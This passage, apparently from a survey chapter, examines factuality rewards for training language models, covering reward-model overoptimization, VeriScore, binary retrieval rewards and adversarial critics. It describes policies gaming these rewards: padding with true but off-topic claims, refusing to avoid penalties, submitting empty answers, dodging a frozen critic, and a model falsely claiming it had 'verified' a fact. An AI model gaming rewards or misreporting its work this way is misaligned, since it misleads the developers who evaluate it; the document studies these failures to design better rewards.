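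A variation on the worked case shows how J can mislead. Suppose a verifier catches every false claim except invented awards, which it always accepts, and one in five of the policy's false claims is an invented award. The false-positive rate is 20% and, with a false-negative rate of 10%, J is 0.7 as before. If training then turns all of the policy's false claims into invented awards, the false-positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to −0.1, because the verifier accepts every invented award but only 90% of true claims.

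Ordinary language-model judges have faults like this without anyone planting them. They can approve some inputs with no real content, including empty answers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, five of ten training runs against such a judge collapsed, and most of these ended with the policy submitting empty answers.

### Training too hard on a learned score

A reward model's errors are also systematic, since its score depends only on the text. The classic study of the consequences is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a reward model with six billion parameters played the part of the human judges. The researchers fitted smaller reward models to its choices and optimized responses against these proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the large model's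 score first rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed

R = d × (α − β × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants estimated from the results. R peaks when d = exp(α/β − 1), and any further training makes the responses worse.

The large model's score peaked higher when the proxy was larger or was fitted to more comparisons, but proxies fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the large model's score at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

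Gao and colleagues show that independent, normally distributed noise would reduce the gains from selection but never reverse them, as in the *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulation. The decline therefore points to a different kind of error, such as the proxy scoring some features of the text too highly.

The large model didn't look anything up either, so the experiment measures how far a policy drifts from what a larger reward model scores highly, not how far it drifts from the truth. A policy could raise both models' scores by inventing awards for the chemist.

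A recent follow-up estimates how much more data would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min( K, ln M ) )

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human judges and up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that a policy gains nothing by moving further from its starting point once K exceeds roughly ln M. More data raises this limit very slowly. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would increase the achievable gain by only about 9%.

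### What reward models do well

Reward models are still useful, because checking facts doesn't measure most of what readers want from a text. A list of 20 true but trivial facts about the chemist, in random order, would have a factual precision of 1.0, but nobody would want to read it. On *RewardBench 2*, the same small Skywork model that scored 84.6% on factuality scored 98.4% at telling a good answer from ones that missed the point of the request, and 96.7% on whether to comply with or refuse sensitive requests. It scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, but a simple program can check many of those.

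The benchmark also tests reward models on questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score any right answer above any wrong one, without scoring one right answer much higher than another. Reward models for open-ended writing also need to give similar scores to different good responses.

Training on these scores works in practice. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train an open model that had averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The best resulting policy scored higher than a comparable model trained directly on the preference data, which scored 60.3. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on *RewardBench 2* produced similarly good policies. But results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model had a high score. A developer who wants better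 prose and more relevant answers may therefore do well with an inexpensive reward model built from the same base as the policy, and can save the budget for searches that check the claims.

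## Rewards computed by checking each claim

A program that looks up claims can determine whether a chemist was born in 1931 or 1934, which a reward model usually can't do. Researchers first built such programs to compare finished models, and developers later used them to compute rewards.

### Extract, search and judge

FActScore splits a biography into atomic facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. Min and colleagues first had people do this work. Freelancers corrected a language model's draft list of facts, and a second group marked each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request. This cost $4 per biography, or about 12 cents for each of the 35 facts in an average ChatGPT biography. A single verdict in JSFactCheckBench cost about 20 times that per-fact amount, probably because those annotators had to search several web pages, while the freelancers could start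 from the person's Wikipedia article.

The automatic version of FActScore uses a language model to judge each fact against retrieved passages. It estimated the scores that people gave to whole models with an error below 2%. That is accurate enough to rank models, but a reward has to rank individual biographies, and the average over many biographies can hide errors on single claims because they cancel out. FActScore also gives every fact the same weight, so the chemist's main discovery counts as much as the name of her school. Responses that decline to answer are left out of the average.

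Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adapted the method to texts other than biographies. Their program, VeriScore, has three steps:

1. A language model reads the text one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace "she" with the chemist's name. It writes out the claims that a source could confirm or refute, and skips advice, opinions and fiction.
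2. Each claim becomes a Google query. The program keeps the titles, links and short snippets of up to ten results.
3. A language model decides whether these results support the claim.

The score combines precision with a rough measure of recall. If S claims are supported and K is the median number of claims that the tested models make on such prompts, recall is S/K, up to a maximum of 1, and the score is

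F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With K = 20, the chemist's biography has precision and recall of 0.8, so it scores 0.8. The version with only four claims, all true, scores 0.33. Recall here depends only on how many supported claims the text makes, so leaving out her main discovery doesn't lower a biography's score if it mentions enough other facts.

To see how well the last step works, three annotators judged 320 claims against the search results. They found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Claims were usually inconclusive because they had a part that no result mentioned. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported.

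VeriScore gives full credit to a true claim even if it is irrelevant, while the human version of FActScore counts irrelevant facts against the model, and this difference matters for rewards. Min and colleagues' annotators could mark facts as irrelevant. ChatGPT's score of 58.3%, for example, is the number of its supported facts divided by all its facts, including the irrelevant ones. SAFE, a program that came between the two, checked relevance automatically, but Song, Kim and Iyyer left this check out of VeriScore because it was expensive and also removed claims worth checking.

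VeriScore also rejects many supported claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) labeled 300 claims by hand. Where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If these shares hold for biographies in which it accepts 35 claims in 100, it accepts about 34 supported claims and one unsupported one, and wrongly rejects about 23 of the other 65. Its false-negative rate would then be around 40% and its false-positive rate around 2%. These estimates are rough because the annotators agreed on only 78% of the claims.

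### From scores to preference pairs

Early training methods used these scores offline, with developers collecting and scoring all the responses before training began. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) introduced FactTune, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt, a program scores each for truthfulness, and the higher-scoring response in a pair becomes the preferred one. One version scored responses with FActScore, and another used the model's own confidence and needed no reference text.

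The model then learns from the pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss as the Bradley–Terry reward model in the previous section, but replaces the reward model's score with

β × ln[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

The implicit reward in direct preference optimization (DPO) is large for responses that have become more likely than they were under the starting model. Training on a pair in which Biography A, with 18 true claims out of 20, is preferred to Biography D, with 12, makes A more likely relative to D but also reinforces A's two false claims. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by labeling every sentence and training only on the correct sentences of the preferred response and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

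Offline pairs are convenient when checking is slow, because training doesn't have to wait for the results. But they come from the model as it was before training, so they go out of date as it changes. The model can also learn from the pairs to write less, because more accurate responses tend to be shorter. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta trained a model this way, they used only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 10%. Precision rose by 22.8 points, but GPT-4o, used as a judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

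### A live reward with three terms

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues then used VeriScore as a reward during training, in work first posted in August 2025. The main obstacle was that the original program took two minutes to check a response, because it processed sentences and claims largely in sequence. The team sent all the extraction requests for a response together, did the same with the verdicts, and ran the searches in parallel, which cut the average time to under five seconds. *VeriFastScore* (2025) also offers a faster version of the program.

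Checking claims in parallel takes less time but the same amount of work. The checker ran on 32 H100 graphics processors, compared with 40 for training the policy and generating its responses. A run with 4,000 prompts, four rollouts per prompt and about 40 claims per rollout needs about 640,000 searches. At the 2.5 cents per search that *VEX-Bench* assumes, these would cost $16,000, though a large buyer may pay less.

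For a response with T claims, F of them supported, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × W

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a response has no claims. The second term rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model judges the response better than a reference answer from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The policy writes out its reasoning before answering, and a response that doesn't follow the required format for these two parts gets a reward of −1 instead.

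The table shows the first two terms for texts of different lengths.

| Text | First term | Total with λ = 0.01 | Total with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, true | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.569 |
| 5 claims, all true | 0.833 | 0.851 | 1.012 |
| 20 claims, 16 true | 0.762 | 0.790 | 1.045 |

The five-claim text scores higher on precision alone. With λ = 0.1, the chemist's full biography scores higher, by 1.045 to 1.012. The order changes at a λ of about 0.07, so the five-claim text still scores higher at the smaller λ in the table.

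The formula also determines when another claim is worth adding. If the claim has a probability p of being true, it raises the first term on average only if

p > F/(T + 1)

For a biography with 16 true claims in 20, another claim must be more than 76% likely to be true to be worth including. With λ = 0.1 the threshold falls to about 68%, so the policy can include less certain facts. This incentive is sensible for facts about the chemist, but a general truth such as "chemists study matter" has a probability close to 100%, so it passes any threshold.

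### True claims about something else

A policy can exploit this kind of reward by changing the subject. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then stated many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but nearly useless, because it contained so little about Wildes.

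W is meant to prevent this. To test it, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different parts of the reward. The figures are averages over six sets of factual prompts, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
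| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and win (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the best precision and the second-highest number of supported claims had the worst win rate. A developer who looked only at VeriScore would have chosen that model. Adding the detail term to the precision reward raised precision, because the model added general statements that were almost certainly true.

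Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also warn that a model trained only for precision will write short answers. Their ablation doesn't show this, since the precision-only model stated more supported facts than the original. One possible reason is the 1 in the reward's denominator, which gives five true claims a higher score than a single true claim.

The team trained the main model with a reward that combined precision and the win term, with λ set to zero. Its precision was 23.1 points higher than the original model's, and it stated 23% more supported facts. It did less well on biographies, where precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%. VeriScore still found no support for more than half the claims in these biographies, though many of them would be true if the false-negative rate were similar to the one estimated above.

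All the published results rely on automatic judges. The team used the original, slower VeriScore for the final test, with different language models from those in training. This guards against a policy that exploits the quirks of one judge model, but not against one that exploits what every version of VeriScore rewards, such as true claims about immigration law. Only the win rate, among the measures in the table, could detect the second kind of exploitation.

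### Reasoning without looking anything up

The same tests showed that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, hallucinated more than comparable models without reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. QwQ-32B had 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. QwQ stated more supported facts than Qwen, so its lower precision may partly result from giving more detail, but R1 stated fewer than V3. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning focused on mathematics and code, where the reward doesn't penalize an invented date. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the comparison can't show whether newer ones have the same weakness.

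A model trained with the factual reward summarizes, defines and compares more in its reasoning, and it leaves out uncertain details. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented an annual number of emergency visits, which the trained model omitted. But the trained model's reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer. It justified the hospital's address with "I've verified it before", although the model had no search engine. VeriScore checks only the final answer, so the reward doesn't penalize false statements in the reasoning.

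### An outside test

Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model with this reward for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original run, and updated only a small set of added parameters. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general factual questions, but the number of supported claims fell. The researchers say that this shorter run doesn't test the full method. The untrained model scored 35.8% on their biographies, about ten points more than on Meta's, so scores from the two tests aren't directly comparable.

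The study also shows that the relevance term is weak. The team left it out of an early run by mistake. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the resulting model wrote that it had no information on him and described what garden designers do. The first term of the reward was 0.93. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote mostly about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, and the first term was 0.67. After the team restored the relevance term and trained again, the average reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

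For example, suppose the chemist's biography has 16 true claims out of 20 and wins its comparison, which is worth 0.1. Adding 16 true but irrelevant claims raises the first term from 0.762 to 0.865, so the total reward would be slightly higher even if the biography no longer won. The gain is larger when the model can produce few true claims about its subject. With five true claims out of 20, the first term is 0.238, and replacing all 20 with general truths would raise it to 0.952.

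About 36% of the biographies from the retrained model contained such claims, so the reward doesn't remove them, at least in a short run. The reward didn't necessarily cause them, because the other models that wrote full-length answers had at least as many. A stronger relevance term might remove them, but it would give more influence to a judge that doesn't look anything up.

Counting claims can also give credit for repetition. VeriScore credited one biography separately for calling its subject a community leader, for repeating this in slightly different words, and for calling her an activist. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the report on a medical model, describes a factuality reward that groups similar claims, keeps one from each group, and weights it by how closely it matches the sentences of the response. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models writing from supplied documents exploit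 rewards for faithfulness to those documents by copying from them, and that common defenses only move the problem elsewhere.

### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, October 2025) replaces claim counts with a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. It uses the contradiction check mentioned in the background section and gives a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Biography A, with two false claims, and Biography D, with eight, would both get 0 if the retrieved pages contradict at least one claim in each.

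The team collected the web pages before training. For each prompt, they searched Google using an existing answer from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They stored up to ten pages per prompt and dropped prompts with fewer than three. During training, a simple keyword-based search picks the eight most relevant 512-token passages. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads these passages together with the whole response, without extracting claims. The policy's rollouts trigger no new web searches.

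Checking this way was two to four times as fast as using VeriScore as the reward. It should also cost much less. The passages and a 500-token biography come to about 4,600 tokens, which would cost 0.14 cents at the input price used in the previous section. The training run, with 4,000 prompts and 32,000 rollouts, would therefore cost about $44 for input, plus $100 for one search per prompt and an additional amount for the verifier's output. Using the *VEX-Bench* agent for the same run would cost $5,700. However, the paper doesn't report how many errors its verifier misses.

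The table compares several rewards on Qwen3-8B. The hallucination rate is the share of unsupported claims in long answers and the share of wrong answers to short questions. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a response over a reference answer, adjusted for length.

| Training | Long answers: hallucination rate | Short questions: hallucination rate | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
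| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO with VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Language model's rating of quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore as a continuous reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR cut hallucinations in long answers by 39.3% relative to the untrained model. The hallucination rates in the paper's introduction, 76.2% and 45.8%, are for biographies alone. The continuous reward reduced hallucinations in long answers nearly as much but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for Binary RAR. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the continuous reward lowered the score by about 8%, and Binary RAR raised it slightly.

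The policy made this gain by dropping claims, most of them wrong. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy's scores on mathematics and coding tests stayed about the same.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

A refusal contradicts nothing, so a policy could earn the full reward from Binary RAR by refusing every question. After training, the policy refused 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short questions that includes many about obscure subjects. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When told to guess, it was right as often as before training, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

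The KL penalty helps to explain why it still answers. The policy that best balances the reward r against the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × exp(r/β)

A reward of 0 or 1 multiplies the probability of every passing response, relative to failing ones, by the same factor, exp(1/β). At the β of 0.001 that Chen, Asai and colleagues used for the 8B model, this factor is so large that failing responses practically disappear. The passing responses keep their original proportions to one another. The example below uses invented probabilities for the starting model and assumes a perfect verifier.

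| Question | Before: right, wrong, "I don't know" | Best policy: right, "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 60%, 39%, 1% | 98%, 2% |
| Half-remembered fact | 20%, 79%, 1% | 95%, 5% |
| Obscure fact | 0.1%, 98.9%, 1% | 9%, 91% |

The policy answers questions where right answers were already more common than refusals, and refuses the rest. Real training doesn't reach this point, and the middle row applies only to questions the policy trains on. On a new question, it can't identify which of its partly learned answers is right, so it can only learn to recognize its own uncertainty.

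In one of the team's experiments, a β of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative responses, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. The 8B model in the table used 0.001 without this problem, so the right value seems to depend on the model. The researchers also stopped training if any benchmark score fell by more than 10%, so Binary RAR's small effect on other abilities is partly due to this monitoring.

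A reward that gives points for refusing can also make a test score misleading. Amatya and colleagues examined KnowRL, a method for short questions that gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for refusing and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering earns more on average than refusing only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. On 500 questions, they reproduced the published rise in accuracy, from 2.0% to 5.7%, but this score excludes refusals. Refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of right answers fell from nine to two.

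### What an all-or-nothing reward does to long texts

The chance that a text is entirely true falls quickly with its length. If each of its n claims is true with probability p, independently of the others, the whole text is true with probability pⁿ.

| Claims in the text | 80% of claims true | 95% of claims true | 99% of claims true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% | 82% |
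| 50 | under 0.01% | 8% | 61% |

Such a reward favors short texts even when the policy is quite accurate. At 95% accuracy, a policy can raise its chance of reward from 36% to 77% by cutting a biography from 20 claims to five. The KL penalty limits this shortening but doesn't remove the incentive. Real errors tend to cluster, because one mistaken identity can make a dozen claims false, so long texts earn the reward somewhat more often than shown in the table.

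The greater problem with an inaccurate policy is that it rarely gets any reward to learn from. If the policy writing the chemist's biography gets 80% of claims right, a group of eight rollouts contains no entirely true biography 91% of the time. All eight binary rewards are then zero, and the group gives GRPO no training signal. A continuous reward would still score a biography with 18 true claims above one with 12.

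False rejections make this worse. If a checker that looks for support for each claim wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, a biography with 20 claims, all true, passes only 12% of the time. At the 40% rate estimated above for VeriScore, it would almost never pass. The continuous reward works much better, because the same biography would still score about 0.9 for precision at the 10% rate and 0.6 at the 40% rate, usually more than a worse biography would.

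Binary RAR largely avoids false rejections by searching for contradictions instead of support. If the stored pages don't mention the chemist's doctoral supervisor, a check that requires support rejects the true name, while Binary RAR accepts it. Reliable pages seldom contradict true claims. If a wrong page or a verifier error produced a contradiction for one true claim in 200, the perfect biography would still pass 90% of the time.

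In exchange, the contradiction check accepts false claims that the pages don't address, as the verifier's instructions explicitly allow. A false claim that the chemist won the Tilden Prize passes unless a page lists the chemist's awards or otherwise rules it out. In Song, Kim and Iyyer's human labels, the search results contradicted only nine of the 144 claims they didn't support. A contradiction check could therefore miss many false claims, although many of the unsupported claims may have been true, and whole pages should contradict more claims than snippets do.

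If the pages have a one-in-four chance of contradicting each false claim, the chemist's biography, which contains four false claims, passes 32% of the time. This makes the reward less sparse, so more groups produce a learning signal. But the policy can now earn more reward by replacing a wrong birth year, which many pages would contradict, with a wrong early employer, which none would.

Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiments show no sign that this happened on a large scale. Their test of long answers counted a claim as a hallucination if the evidence didn't support it, whether or not anything contradicted it, and the hallucination rate still fell sharply. But enough had been written about the subjects of the test questions to check claims about them, and the researchers had dropped training prompts with fewer than three usable pages. A policy trained on people as obscure as the chemist would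 have more chances to exploit the gap. The stored pages also came from a search based on one existing answer, so they are probably less useful for checking claims on topics that answer left out.

### Which reward works better

Neither paper shows which reward is better. Chen, Asai and colleagues compared Binary RAR with a continuous reward based on VeriScore, but they describe that reward as the share of supported claims and mention no relevance term. It is therefore closest to Meta's precision-only version, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already found to reduce the win rate to 43.5%. Adding the win term raised the win rate to 54.4%. The 22.8% fall on AlpacaEval is good evidence against training on precision alone but weak evidence against Meta's final design.

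Chen, Kulikov and colleagues didn't test an all-or-nothing reward. The two teams also used different starting models, prompts and measures of quality.

Even the comparison within *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* changes several things. Binary RAR gives no partial credit, checks for contradictions instead of support, and is applied to the response as a whole. The researchers varied some of these separately. Rewarding the share of claims that nothing contradicted led to less relevant answers, and using a 0-to-10 rating from the same verifier rewarded certain styles. They also tested a pass-or-fail version of VeriScore, in which a response passed if at least half its claims had support. This lowered the quality of the answers, but the standard was much weaker than requiring no errors, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a claim-by-claim checker allows none.

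Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) compare the two rewards more directly in *Only Say What You Know*. They trained several models with each reward, and their version of the continuous reward included Meta's detail and relevance terms. The table shows average F1@K scores on five sets of factual prompts.

| Model | Untrained | Continuous reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
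| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The results for the two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points. Both rewards improved Llama by more than six points and did little for the smaller Qwen models, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of reward. The lack of progress on Qwen3-8B is surprising, because Chen, Asai and colleagues had greatly reduced its hallucinations. The F1@K score can't fully explain it, since a model that drops false claims and keeps the true ones should score higher. Different prompts or training lengths may be responsible. Luo and colleagues were also testing these rewards as alternatives to their own method, which trains models to mark unreliable steps in their reasoning, so they had less reason to tune them.

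F1@K also gives credit for irrelevant true claims, so the near tie doesn't show that the two rewards produce equally useful answers. People could judge usefulness, and could also catch false claims that no web page contradicts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did no human check because of the cost, which they put at $4 per response, the price Min and colleagues paid. At that price, checking the 183 standard biographies from each of two models, one trained with each reward, would cost about $1,500.

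## Checking fewer claims

Checking every claim in every rollout makes a factual reward expensive. A developer can instead check a few claims at random, have a model pick out the likely errors, or do most of the checking once, before training starts.

### A random sample

Suppose a checker picks one of the 20 claims in the chemist's biography at random and gives the biography a reward of 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Since 16 claims are true, the reward averages 0.8 over many draws, which equals the biography's factual precision. The reward is therefore an unbiased estimate of precision, but a very noisy one. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its standard deviation is 0.4, while the precision of Biography B (16 true claims) and Biography C (14) differs by only 0.1. If the checker draws one claim from each, B gets the higher reward 24% of the time, C gets it 14% of the time,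 and they tie 62% of the time.

More draws reduce the noise. If the checker draws b different claims from a text with n claims, of which a share p are true, the variance of the score is

p(1 − p)/b × (n − b)/(n − 1)

The table applies this to the chemist's biography. The last two columns show the chance that the checks find at least one error, first with the biography's four false claims and then with only one.

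| Claims checked | Standard deviation of the score | Finds an error, four false claims | Finds an error, one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 72% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Noise also averages out across rollouts, so a developer can spread the same number of checks over more texts. For example, 160 checks can cover every claim in eight biographies or one claim in each of 160 biographies. For a mix of biographies like A to D, the one-claim reward has about 15 times the variance of the full-check reward, but there are 20 times as many rewards. By this rough measure, checking one claim per biography gives a slightly less noisy training signal, although the policy has to write 20 times as many texts.

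If one annotator checked one random claim in each of the 32,000 texts in the earlier training run, at $2.50 per claim, the total would be $80,000, compared with $904,000 for checking all the claims. The checker would still have to list all the claims in a text before drawing one. It could pick a random sentence and list only the claims in that sentence, but then claims from sentences with few claims would be drawn too often.

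Random checks become less useful as the policy improves. Once 98% of its claims are true, 85% of groups of eight rollouts contain no failed check, and these groups give GRPO no learning signal.

They are also a poor way to establish that a whole text is correct. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much a reader should trust a text that has passed a partial check. The chance that b random checks miss all f false claims among n is

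q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If a share g of texts is free of errors to begin with, the probability that a text that passes is free of errors is

g / ( g + (1 − g) × q )

Suppose half of all biographies are flawless and the other half each contain one false claim among 20. Passing five checks raises the probability that a biography is flawless from 50% to only 57%. Longer texts need more checks. If the flawed texts have two false claims each, reaching an 80% probability takes five checks for a text with 10 claims and 40 checks for one with 80 claims.

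If the developer rewarded only texts that pass all their checks, a policy could exploit this by adding trivial claims. The chemist's biography passes five random checks 28% of the time. Adding 20 true but trivial claims would raise this to 57% without correcting any of the four errors. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the pattern on sets of claims from two fact-checking datasets, but they used the datasets' labels as the verdicts, so the experiment mainly tests the arithmetic. With a fallible checker, a pass would be even weaker evidence that a text is accurate.

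### The claim most likely to be false

Finding rare errors with few checks requires some idea of where they are. In *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic), Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a second model, the critic, to identify the claim in a text most likely to be false. An outside validator then checks only that claim. The paper was first posted in November 2025.

The method starts from an all-or-nothing goal, much like the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues. Let R(x, y, c) be 1 if response y to prompt x meets criterion c, and 0 if it doesn't. For a biography, each criterion is that a particular claim is true. The response meets every criterion only if the product of all these values is 1. Because each value is 0 or 1, the product equals the smallest of them:

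product of R(x, y, c) over all c = minimum of R(x, y, c) over all c

One false claim is therefore enough to settle that the chemist's biography fails, and the other 19 don't matter. However, searching for the minimum by checking claims one after another could take just as many checks as before. Wu and colleagues replace the search with the critic, which reads the response and proposes a criterion. The writer (the policy) tries to make the average of R as high as possible, and the critic tries to make it as low as possible:

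maximum over writers, minimum over critics, of the average of R(x, y, c)

Here y comes from the writer and c from the critic. This problem has the same solution as the original, provided the critic can find a false claim whenever there is one. A critic that picked claims at random would bring the average back to 0.8, the precision of the chemist's biography. A perfect critic would bring it down to 0, and real critics fall in between.

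In the biography experiment, each round of training had four steps:

1. The writer produced ten biographies of each person.
2. The critic named four suspect claims in each biography, giving a reason and the number of the sentence for each. It worked from memory, without searching.
3. The validator first confirmed that the sentence really made the claim, since the critic could otherwise earn rewards by inventing errors. It then checked the claim against Wikipedia, using part of FActScore.
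4. Both models learned from the verdicts by direct preference optimization. The writer learned to prefer biographies that survived the check, and the critic learned to prefer accusations that the validator upheld.

Training the writer requires only one verdict per biography, but the critic learns by comparing successful accusations with failed ones. The validator receives only the claim, so the critic's accusations don't have to be persuasive, unlike the critiques that AI assistants write for human judges.

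Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to write biographies of 120 people and tested them on 50 others. They compared RLAC with FactTune, which checks every fact, and with ArmoRM, a reward model that combines scores for several fixed qualities and does not look up facts. The table shows the 8B model's results for eight-sentence biographies.

| Training | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | FActScore | Claims checked in training |
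|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | 0 |
| FactTune | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC checked 5.7 times fewer claims than FactTune and scored slightly higher. It also scored 0.010 to 0.042 higher with the smaller model and with four-sentence biographies. With only 50 test biographies, a difference of 0.022 could easily be chance, and FactTune's biographies contained slightly more supported facts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a critic can match exhaustive checking than that a critic can outperform it.

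ArmoRM did much worse, as you would expect from a reward model that can't distinguish a true birth year from a false one. On four-sentence biographies, it lowered the 8B model's score from 0.696 to 0.654.

The number of claims checked doesn't include the cost of the critic, which is as large as the writer and also needs training. Running the critic costs little compared with 30 searches, but training it can cost more than training the writer, depending on how many of its accusations the developer uses.

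### Frozen and weak critics

The first version of *RLAC* (2025) tests whether the critic has to keep learning. With the 4B model and eight-sentence biographies, the team froze the critic in one run and replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones in another.

| Training | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
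| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

The writer trained with the frozen critic achieved the higher FActScore, but it did so by stating fewer facts, including fewer true ones. It also learned to avoid the critic's accusations. By the end, about 81% of the frozen critic's accusations failed, compared with only about 60% for a trained critic. The 81% is close to the share of true claims in the writer's biographies, so the frozen critic was probably finding errors hardly more often than if it had picked claims at random.

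Even the trained critic needs time to become useful. Early in the 8B run, the writer's FActScore fell from 0.653 to 0.641 because the critic was naming minor errors or true claims. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a more serious failure in a different setup, where a critic had to tell real reasoning from generated reasoning. A critic smaller than the writer learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps and scored well on test pairs, but it gave the writer no useful training signal.

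A critic that works from memory is limited in how well it can judge factual claims. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge claims without searching. Qwen3-8B accepted about 89% of unsupported claims, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 accepted between 42% and 69%, depending on the test set. A critic's task is easier because it only has to pick the most doubtful claim, and it can learn from the validator that dates and awards are often wrong. But if it never picks the chemist's invented early employer, the validator will never check that claim, however accurate the validator is.

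A critic strong enough to find an error whenever one exists would give a reward of 0 to every biography with at least one false claim, and most groups would again contain no differences to learn from. An imperfect critic is more likely to find an error in a biography with eight errors than in one with two, so on average it gives partial credit.

The critic also earns its reward when the validator wrongly rejects a true claim. Under random checking, a validator that rejects 10% of true claims lowers the average reward only a little. But a critic that has learned which kinds of true facts Wikipedia omits could pick one out in every biography, and the writer would learn to leave such facts out. Wu and colleagues' results can't rule this out, because the FActScore test also counts these facts as unsupported.

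### Beyond Wikipedia biographies

All 170 people in the experiment came from a collection of Wikipedia biographies, so the validator had an article about each of them to check claims against. If the chemist had no article, the validator would reject nearly every claim, and the critic could win by naming almost any of them.

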